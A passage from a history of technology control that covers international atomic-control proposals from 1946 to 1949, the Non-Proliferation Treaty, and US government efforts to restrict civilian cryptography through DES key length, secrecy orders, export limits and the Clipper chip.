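In 1945 most people who wanted to outlaw the bomb assumed that countries would run their own atomic programmes, promise not to make weapons, and let inspectors check. The consultants began with the same assumption but unanimously gave it up.

The main difficulty was that a country does much the same work whether it wants electricity or bombs. An inspector who finds a legal plutonium reactor running learns very little, because the danger depends on how its owners intend to use the plutonium.

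Inspection on the necessary scale would also be hard to bear. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, question officials of any rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. Every inquiry would imply that the host government was lying. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else.

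They also doubted that good people would take the job. Work that was only policing might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, and such a force would soon fall behind the science. Its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Even a government that intended to keep its promise might start a secret programme because it suspected its neighbour of having one.

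Barnard and colleagues argued against relying on inspection as the only safeguard. They still thought inspection was vital, and looked for an arrangement that would leave inspectors with much less to do.

### An authority that owned the mines

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. No country or company could lawfully do any of these things. Opening a uranium mine would itself be a violation for anyone else, so other countries would not have to wait for proof of what the ore was for.

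The consultants thought that an authority with real work to do would attract able scientists and engineers, who would make better inspectors. An engineer advising a national power station could see whether anything was wrong. The Authority could also choose deposits and processes that were easy to audit. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in.

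The Authority would also study atomic explosives, since it had to know at least as much as anyone who might try to evade it. This would make it very powerful, but the consultants said less about who would control it. They suggested that the Security Council might oversee it, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, and left the details to whoever wrote its charter.

The scheme depended on controlling uranium. The consultants argued that no one could start a chain reaction without it, and that thorium was useful only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. They were too confident that nobody could reproduce fusion on earth in the foreseeable future, since the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But that bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, so their argument about uranium still held.

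The Anglo-American attempt to buy up the supply of ore failed because of poor deposits. These would have been less of a problem for the Authority, because they require huge mines, which a government would struggle to hide. The Authority's geologists would still have needed the freedom to travel anywhere, including in the Soviet Union.

### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants wanted the Authority to run only dangerous activities. They called an activity dangerous if it went a long way towards solving one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. On this test, the Authority would run uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and weapons research. Mining counted as dangerous because it supplied the raw material, even though a mine's owner would still need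 several factories to make a bomb.

Countries and private firms could do the rest, under licence where necessary. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research needed no limits. Small research reactors also seemed safe, because they neither held nor produced enough material for a bomb.

Large power stations were a marginal case. The consultants were willing to license them if the fuel had been treated to make it useless for weapons and the design left no room to insert fresh uranium or thorium, which the reactor would turn into bomb material. They estimated that a government diverting the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

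All these safe activities depended on dangerous ones, because only the Authority's own plants could make the fuel. Those plants would also produce power as a by-product, roughly one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the licensed stations, so about half the world's atomic electricity would have belonged to an international monopoly. The consultants expected new discoveries to shift the boundary between safe and dangerous activities, and they gave the Authority the job of reviewing it. They admitted that it would be hard to take an activity back from a country that already had it.

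### The warning from a seizure

The Authority could not have defended its plants. Barnard and colleagues thought that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token against the host country's army. Instead, they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a marked advantage. If one government seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know at once that it was preparing for atomic war, and other governments could take over the plants in their own countries.

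The plan was therefore designed to prevent a surprise attack, but it could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb. Stocks would be small and kept as far as possible in forms unsuitable for weapons, so a country that broke the agreement would need time before it could attack. Its neighbours could use that time to negotiate, arm or go to war.

This gave some protection to the great powers, which could expect to have plants. It is less clear what a small country without one would have done. The plan would also have put bomb-making equipment in places that did not yet have it, including the Soviet Union. The consultants accepted this, pointing out that with Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos all in the United States, other countries could rely only on American good intentions or secret programmes of their own.

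### Denatured fuel and the official correction

The consultants proposed to denature reactor fuel to make it useless for weapons. The Authority would mix the explosive material with another isotope, or form, of the same element, for example uranium-235 with uranium-238. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode, and ordinary chemistry could not separate the two isotopes.

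The consultants said that a determined country could remove the added isotope, though only with complex plants and considerable skill. They also warned that better bomb designs might one day use denatured material. Readers thought denaturing offered a stronger guarantee than this, and Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to clarify the idea. Their statement appears in a Department of State press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Twelve people signed it, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium.

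The signatories expected denaturing to help, but wrote that a system based only on it could not provide adequate safety. A country that wanted to undo the denaturing would probably need between one and three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, the delay might be only some months. It would be unwise to count on even a year unless the world could be reasonably sure that there were no such plants. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb less effective but would not prevent one from being made.

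Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out, and say it is not technically possible. Their criticism is fair for plutonium but too harsh for uranium. In 1962 the United States exploded a test device that used reactor-grade plutonium. Ordinary power-station uranium fuel, however, contains only a few per cent uranium-235 and cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment, although modern centrifuges have made that step much easier to hide than it was in 1946.

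### The handover in stages

American knowledge and property would pass to the Authority over a period of years. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee described at least four steps in the release of information:

1. While the United Nations and national legislatures debated the plan, they would learn enough to judge whether it could work.
2. Once governments had created the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science.
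3. When it was ready to take over industrial production, it would receive the manufacturing know-how.
4. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end, when it began its own research on explosives.

The committee thought the first release might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise make bombs within five years, and it seriously doubted that any country outside Britain and Canada could work so fast. Even by the Army's own standards, the release would have given away little. The consultants compared it with a secret study from December 1945, in which seven leading Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the country's atomic information by how soon it could be published. Everything needed for the debate was either already public or in categories that the seven had recommended releasing, at once or eventually, even without international control.

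The Authority would take control of property in a similar order, starting with raw materials everywhere, then production plants, and finally explosives. Neither the consultants nor the committee set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Both told American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the country would still have its plants and remain in a favourable position.

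### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to deliver the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he had the authority to change it. On 14 June 1946 he presented his own version to the United Nations commission.

Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its role, leaving much of the mining and refining to private industry. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which could include atomic attack. He also proposed barring permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect themselves or a friend from punishment in atomic matters. He wanted the process to begin with a survey of raw materials, which in practice meant that the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists before the United States had given up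 anything comparable.

Baruch made the veto the centre of his campaign, but several Americans thought it was irrelevant. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council, and that a vote would not help them if they were unwilling to fight. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had exaggerated the issue's importance at home and could no longer back down.

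The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament first. Countries would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and, within three months of its taking effect, destroy any they had. Two committees would then work on exchanging information and ensuring compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have had to disarm before anyone had worked out how to detect a secret Soviet programme, which they found unacceptable. Historians think the Soviet government expected them to refuse.

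On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the commission admitted a stalemate in its third report, in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

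### What the plan asked of the Soviet Union

The main Soviet objection was to the order of the stages. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs, and the knowledge of how to make them, until the last stage, while the Soviet government would have to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories near the beginning. *Pravda* reasonably asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition. On 1 July, about two weeks after Baruch's speech, the Americans exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini, in the Pacific.

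Wallace put the Soviet case to Truman that summer. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States, he said, was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could leave after the early stages having lost very little.

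Soviet officials also had reason to doubt that the custodian would be neutral. The United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist advising the delegation predicted that any controlling body would probably be American in practice. American bomber crews could also have used a survey of mines and plants to locate them.

A fairer timetable might not have changed the result. By the autumn of 1945 Stalin was fully committed to his own bomb, and he disliked having foreign missions in the country for any purpose. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Each government also wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The Americans had a genuine problem, because if they destroyed their bombs first and a secret Soviet programme then succeeded, they could not undo the mistake.

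### Why it failed, and what secrecy did to the debate

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. They think two difficulties would have troubled any scheme. Every possible order of steps gave someone an early advantage, and inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

Support for the plan was also broad but shallow. Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that a government with a monopoly seriously discussed giving it up, and they attribute this to the shock of the war and the standing of the atomic scientists. But some of the plan's backers, probably including Baruch, wanted an agreement only if the United States had to sacrifice almost nothing for it. They lost interest when relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

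Secrecy made the debate worse. Serious planning for control began only after Hiroshima, because hardly anyone had been allowed to know about the bomb project. Groves could then win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. Early in 1946 Truman expected a long American monopoly, largely because Groves had told him there would be one. Secrecy rules had kept Bush and Conant from pressing their much shorter estimates. The public was also confused about denaturing, because the government could not publish the technical facts that would have explained it.

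Even the armed forces lacked basic information about the American arsenal, as did the Americans deciding what to ask for in exchange for giving up their monopoly. In January 1946 a planning committee drew up an attack on seventeen Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year, by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

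Zaidi and Dafoe think that saving the plan would have taken a much larger change than a better-informed debate, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They wanted to draw lessons for later technologies, including AI, but caution that the comparison is imperfect.

The planners had no good way to deal with a great power that refused to join. Some Americans proposed force. George Fielding Eliot, a military analyst, argued in 1949 that the Soviet Union should accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known as a pacifist, had called for the United States to threaten war. The US government never tried force. The public was tired of war, the Air Force did not know where the Soviet plants were, and the American stockpile held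 only thirteen bombs at the end of 1947.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later adopted the system that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected, in which countries own their atomic plants and inspectors check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has the legal power to store and supply nuclear material, a remnant of the custodian idea, but in practice it became mainly an inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave it most of its work.

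The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a trusted group by law. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and no country that first tested a device after that date can. The criterion had nothing to do with how carefully or peacefully a country behaved. China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964, was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution when the treaty opened for signature. Neither China nor France joined until 1992.

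The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The other members, now more than 180, promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge where they can. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and the five would probably not have signed the treaty if it had.

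Members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the Agency. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to notice in good time if a country diverts roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which the Agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Inspection works fairly well at declared sites. But Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme while a member in good standing, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 war. The Agency has since offered countries an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but joining is voluntary. The consultants' other worry also proved sound, because a member may lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection and then leave the treaty with three months'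 notice.

Countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five recognized nuclear powers have complained about its inequality from the beginning. India refused to sign, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The five do not have to open all their plants to inspectors, and after more than half a century none has disarmed. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 by 2025, mostly because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning the weapons, but no country that has them has joined.

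The treaty's defenders answer that a country without the bomb still gains if its neighbours do not have one either, and that most governments care more about this than about equality with the United States. Members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995, which suggests that many of them accepted the point, though American diplomats worked hard for the extension.

### Kennedy's forecast and the nine

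In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told a press conference that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had exploded a device in 1974 but had no arsenal. Today there are nine: the five recognised holders, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

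The treaty cannot be credited with the whole difference. Kennedy was warning of what might happen "unless we are successful", not predicting failure. Many countries had other reasons to do without the bomb. Sweden was already winding down its weapons research when the treaty opened for signature. West Germany and Japan had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan explored the option in the 1970s and stopped largely because the United States, which defended them, insisted. Selection is also a problem, because a government that does not want the bomb loses little by signing, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

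Still, the treaty probably helped. It let governments give up the bomb with some assurance that their rivals had done the same, and it gave outsiders a legal reason to object when a member cheated. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states. (Ukraine received promises that its borders would be respected, which Russia later broke.) These steps would probably have been harder without a recognised non-nuclear status.

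North Korea is the only country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gone on to build an arsenal. In 1992 inspectors found from samples that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, the kind of early warning Lilienthal's consultants had wanted. Other governments negotiated a 1994 agreement that froze its plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

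## The case for state control of cryptography, 1975 to 2000

When university researchers took up cryptography in the 1970s, the US National Security Agency tried to influence what they published, what inventors patented, and what manufacturers built and exported. It could not control cryptography by counting and guarding a physical material, as governments could with uranium.

The Agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States by the early 1950s and kept it until about 1970, according to *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for newcomers to the Agency. American electronics firms then began to see a market for cipher machines, banks worried about computer fraud, and the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal departments to protect their records on citizens. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published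 the idea of public-key cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in *Stanford Magazine* that the Agency accepted that they had worked without access to secret papers. According to the Agency's internal history, it regarded their technique as classified anyway.

### What the Agency was afraid of

Agency officials thought public research threatened both of the Agency's jobs, reading foreign messages and protecting American ones. Boak wrote that if first-class American mathematicians probed deeply into codebreaking, they were likely to educate the countries the Agency eavesdropped on, which might then improve their ciphers. He thought it possible, though less likely, that someone would publish a method that worked against American systems.

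The Agency might know of a flaw in a foreign ministry's cipher that the ministry has not found. If a professor publishes the flaw, the ministry is warned to replace its machines. The Agency then loses messages it was reading and may need years to find another way in. The Agency worried that other countries would learn to keep their own secrets, whereas the atomic scientists had worried about what other countries would do with a bomb.

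Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the National Security Agency in July 1977, made this case in public. The House Committee on Government Operations reprinted much of what he said in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). In a speech in January 1979, he pointed out that the Agency would have stopped intercepting signals if it never broke a code. He warned that scholars who published widely might repeat some of its successes, and foreign targets would then improve their ciphers. Scholars might also independently discover the principles behind the Agency's own devices and make those devices ineffective.

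American cipher machines and codes were meant to stay in use for so long that a theoretical advance could cut their working lives short. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some equipment then in use dated from not long after the Second World War, and that the Agency was working on codes meant to last through 2030. Boak admitted that none of the Agency's ciphers was provably unbreakable except one-time systems, which use each key only once, and that the rest had only resisted every attack its own staff could think of.

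Boak argued that American professors could reveal useful information to targets other than the Soviet Union. Soviet cryptographers were already excellent and might learn little from them, but the same information could be extremely valuable to a country with less sophisticated ciphers.

Inman told the House committee in March 1980 that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government. British government mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography in secret a few years before Diffie and Hellman. Inman's staff were more worried about what the bright people behind the published ideas might do in the next ten years. He said he could not describe the damage publication had already done, but that the House intelligence committee had seen documented instances, so outsiders had to take his word for it.

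Boak wrote his lectures for colleagues and had no need to win over the public, so they suggest that people inside the Agency really held the view that Inman was presenting. Boak was more candid than Inman about its weak points. He wrote that those who argued for secrecy were capable of claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none. He also saw a possible gain from public cryptography, since most military telephone and radio conversations were still unprotected and a cheap commercial device might be better than nothing.

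In 1978 Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA would like powers over private research similar to those of the Atomic Energy Commission. In a speech a few months later, he described restrictions milder than the "born secret" rule for nuclear information. They would cover only a central core of information, the government would have to prove its case, perhaps before a special court, and anyone who lost money would be compensated. According to the NSA's history, a bill along these lines was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over anything affecting academic freedom. Boak called the NSA's attempts at an atomic analogy half-hearted and noted that the public saw no comparable danger in cryptography.

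### Fifty-six bits

The Agency already had some influence over commercial ciphers through technical standards. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, wanted a single cipher that civilian agencies could use for unclassified data and that manufacturers could build into their products. IBM submitted the winning design, and in January 1977 the Bureau issued it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

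DES has a 56-bit key because the National Security Agency wanted a short one. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that, according to the agency's internal history, it tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) instead gives a reduction from 128 bits to 56. The two accounts probably start from different versions of IBM's cipher. Even the reduction from 64 bits to 56 made an exhaustive search 256 times easier, and a 48-bit key would have made it 256 times easier again.

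Inman later explained that the Agency wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from their competitors, and from anyone else except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. Anyone could have the cipher, but only a government with a great deal of computing power could break it, so key length partly substituted for the control point that cryptography lacked.

A key short enough for the National Security Agency to find by trying every possibility was also short enough for the Soviet Union to find, if it chose to build the machines. And because computing gets steadily cheaper, every year more organisations would be able to do the same. Diffie and Hellman campaigned unsuccessfully for a longer key.

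In other respects the Agency seems to have improved DES. The National Research Council found that some of the Agency's changes strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, which recovers a key by studying how small differences between messages affect their encrypted forms. Few people outside the Agency and IBM knew of this attack at the time. Boak wrote in 1981 that the Agency still saw no way to break DES except by trying all the keys, and that its director had approved the cipher for some classified messages. He would not tell even his own trainees whether the Agency could carry out such a search, because either answer would reveal an upper or lower limit on its abilities and help opponents judge their own systems.

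By 1986 the Agency had certified more than 400 products that used DES. It then announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and promote secret designs built into special hardware. Banks and other industries that relied on DES faced the cost of replacing their equipment. Partly for this reason, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to the Bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

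### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, on Inman's first day as director, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that articles and talks on cryptography might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on exporting weapons. The regulations covered technical data as well as equipment, so a talk with foreigners in the audience could arguably count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the Agency.

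Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could go ahead. Schwartz thought publishing was legal but noted that at least one person, Meyer, disagreed. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend them in court but could not go to jail for them. Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, wanted to present their papers themselves, but after speaking with their families they let Hellman do it, since a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. They stood beside him on stage on 10 October, and the government took no action.

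The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative. In his 1979 speech, Inman also contradicted Meyer's reading of the law, saying he knew of no limits on publishing such information in the United States or on exporting the publications. Justice Department lawyers had gone further in May 1978, advising the White House that using the arms rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their ideas would be unconstitutional. The Agency's general counsel disagreed. The administration did not publish the opinion, so for nearly two years researchers did not know that Justice Department lawyers largely agreed with them.

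### Secrecy orders and grants

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the Agency more control over patent applicants. If the head of a defence agency thought that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office had to order the inventor to keep it secret.

In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Six months later Davida received an order threatening him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who hoped to sell a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order.

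After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and lifted the restriction on the scrambler that October. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it without realising that the material was already in print, and he set up a board of senior staff to review future requests. He had personally approved the scrambler order, however, after his reviewers disagreed, because he believed the Agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. By 1980 the Agency had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

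The power was also limited to people who wanted patents, so an academic could publish a paper without asking anyone. The House committee looked for a broader authority and found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were secret from birth.

Academics did need money, and much of it came from the National Science Foundation, a civilian body. In April 1977 Boak and a colleague, Cecil Corry, visited the Foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave the Agency control over all cryptographic work. The Foundation's officials replied that they had looked into this and found no such directive. They agreed to let Agency staff review grant proposals for technical quality. Corry later thanked them for agreeing to consider the security implications too, but they said they had not agreed to that.

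Technical review did not always give the Agency the warning it wanted. The Agency approved a funding proposal from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who then used the money to help develop RSA. According to the Agency's history, the proposal's wording was so general that nobody spotted the threat.

In August 1980 the Foundation told Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for part of his research. Inman telephoned the next day to say the Agency wanted to fund it. He told *Science* that the proposal had looked like a good way to start the Agency's own grants programme. According to Wallerstein, though, the Agency had concluded that openly publishing the probable results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposals would seriously harm national security. Adleman refused because he feared the Agency might classify his work. That December the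 Foundation approved his grant, on condition that he submit any potentially classifiable results to officials for review and wait up to sixty days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's award and negotiated a change.

### The Study Group and Davida's dissent

With no prospect of a new law, Inman looked for an agreement. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the Agency's general counsel, and Davida.

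The group's members neither sought nor received security clearances, so they had to decide whether publication was dangerous without seeing the evidence. In May they voted seven to one to consider restraints on publication, without deciding whether restraints were desirable. The House committee was uneasy that they had accepted on faith a threat nobody could describe to them. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed the meeting, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the Agency. He compared the group to biologists assessing research in physics.

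The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Early in 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review. The Agency would invite authors to send in their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals, though neither authors nor journals had to take part. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the Agency's director and three by the president's science adviser.

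Davida alone voted against the report. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told the House committee that microprocessors could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight, so a rule that covered only applications would soon cover theory as well. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the Agency would cite the group's report as proof of the need for controls.

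By 1982 the Agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council later found that the Agency had asked for only a few changes and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. The Council described the review procedure as still in effect in 1996, but Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied. Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true.

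These figures do not show that the system would have stopped a dangerous paper. The Agency itself worried that a "blockbuster", a single radical advance, might slip through. Its author might never submit it to the Agency, and even if he or she did, a journal's referees would already have copies. Journals had held back fission papers for Gregory Breit's voluntary review in 1940 partly because physicists feared Germany, and few cryptographers in 1981 had a similar fear. Wallerstein doubted that the Agency's arrangement would suit other sciences, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year.

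### Weak keys for foreigners

Export control gave the Agency most of its remaining power. Inman said in 1979 that he was much less hesitant to restrict exports than to restrict publication at home. The State Department treated most encryption products as munitions, so a manufacturer needed a licence to sell them abroad, and the Agency advised on whether to grant it.

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the software industry to give quick export approval to products that used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Companies could seek permission to export stronger encryption case by case, and banks often received it. Americans could use any cipher they liked within the United States.

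In practice, the export limit on encryption affected Americans too. A software company that wanted to sell worldwide had to maintain two versions of its product or give everyone the weak one. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans ended up with the 40-bit version because it was easier to obtain.

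Walling, Parker and Wood had warned the Commerce Department about export controls much earlier, in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (1981), a report the department had commissioned. They expected American firms to lose some of their technological lead as foreign civilian systems became at least as secure as American ones. They proposed restricting only leading-edge products that were significantly better than what foreign companies sold. They also thought the government defined national security too narrowly, because a country whose banks and telephone networks were easy to attack was not secure. But they worked only from unclassified material, so they could not say how much intelligence the United States would lose by relaxing the rules.

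### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. This worried the police and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who could get a court's permission to tap a line but might then hear only noise. The Agency's older argument had been about foreign governments, but officials now also argued that criminals in the United States would use strong encryption.

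The White House announced its answer on 16 April 1993. The Agency had designed a chip, known as Clipper, which would encrypt calls with a secret cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack had an 80-bit key, so an exhaustive search would take about 17 million times as much work as for DES. The government would be able to read the calls anyway, through key escrow, which worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split that key into two parts, neither of any use without the other, and lodged one part with NIST and the other with an office of the Treasury.
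2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key for that conversation. Each chip encrypted this key with its permanent key and sent the result down the line, together with its serial number.
3. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call, read the serial number, and asked the two offices for the parts of that chip's key.
4. They combined the parts, recovered the key for the conversation, and listened.

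Officials saw this as a fair compromise. Americans would get better protection than DES offered. The government would hold their keys, but two separate offices would have to cooperate before anyone could listen in.

Clipper was voluntary, and critics asked why any criminal would buy a telephone that the police could tap. Its defenders could answer that most criminals are careless and would use whatever came built into popular equipment. This would work only if Clipper became popular, but foreign customers were unlikely to want a telephone whose keys the American government held, and outside experts could not examine the secret cipher. Mandatory escrow would have dealt with competition from other ciphers, but the administration said it did not intend to require it.

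When NIST asked for comments on the plan, nearly all the written ones opposed it, but NIST adopted the standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to verify the data that the police needed. A user could generate fake data until some passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, or under an hour on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The user could then keep Skipjack's strong encryption while leaving the police with useless data.

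AT&T built Clipper into its telephone security device, but hardly anyone outside the government bought it. In September 1995 officials tried again with software, proposing to ease the export of products with keys of up to 64 bits if the maker arranged key escrow.

### How long a key lasts

By then 40-bit keys could already be broken. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and two larger computers. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a DES-encrypted message with a specialised computer nicknamed Deep Crack, which cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second.

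Trying every key takes T = 2ⁿ / r seconds, where n is the number of bits in the key and r is the number of keys tried per second. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so trying them all at 90 billion keys per second takes about 12 seconds. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values, which take about 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. On average, a codebreaker finds the right key halfway through the search, after about six seconds for a 40-bit key and four and a half days for a 56-bit key.

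| Key length | Where it came from | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual export limit from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The Agency's original request for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES as issued in 1977 | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | Proposed export limit with escrow, 1995 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | American version of Netscape's browser | about 10²⁰ years |

Deep Crack could attack only DES, so the other rows are for a hypothetical machine of equal speed designed for each cipher. In July 1998, Deep Crack won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

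The table also shows why compromise on key length was so hard. Once a civil liberties group could break a 56-bit key for $250,000, keys of that length no longer gave governments an advantage over everyone else. But a 128-bit key was far too long for any government to search, so moving to it would end the Agency's ability to read messages by trying every key. Lengths in between could restore the governments' advantage only until computers became fast enough for others to break those keys too.

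### How the controls ended

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study cryptography policy as a whole. Its committee, chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, reported in May 1996. Most of its members, unlike those of the Study Group, received security clearances and heard the Agency's classified case. They concluded that the classified details mattered for some decisions but were not essential to the broad public debate. This weakened the claim that outsiders could not judge the policy.

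The committee accepted that wider use of encryption would make work harder for the police and intelligence agencies, but judged that the advantages were greater. Encryption also prevents crime, because it protects companies from espionage and banks from fraud. Export limits were discouraging American firms from building strong encryption into products sold at home, and would give foreign competitors an opening as demand grew. The committee also thought escrow was too untested for the government to push it on the whole market.

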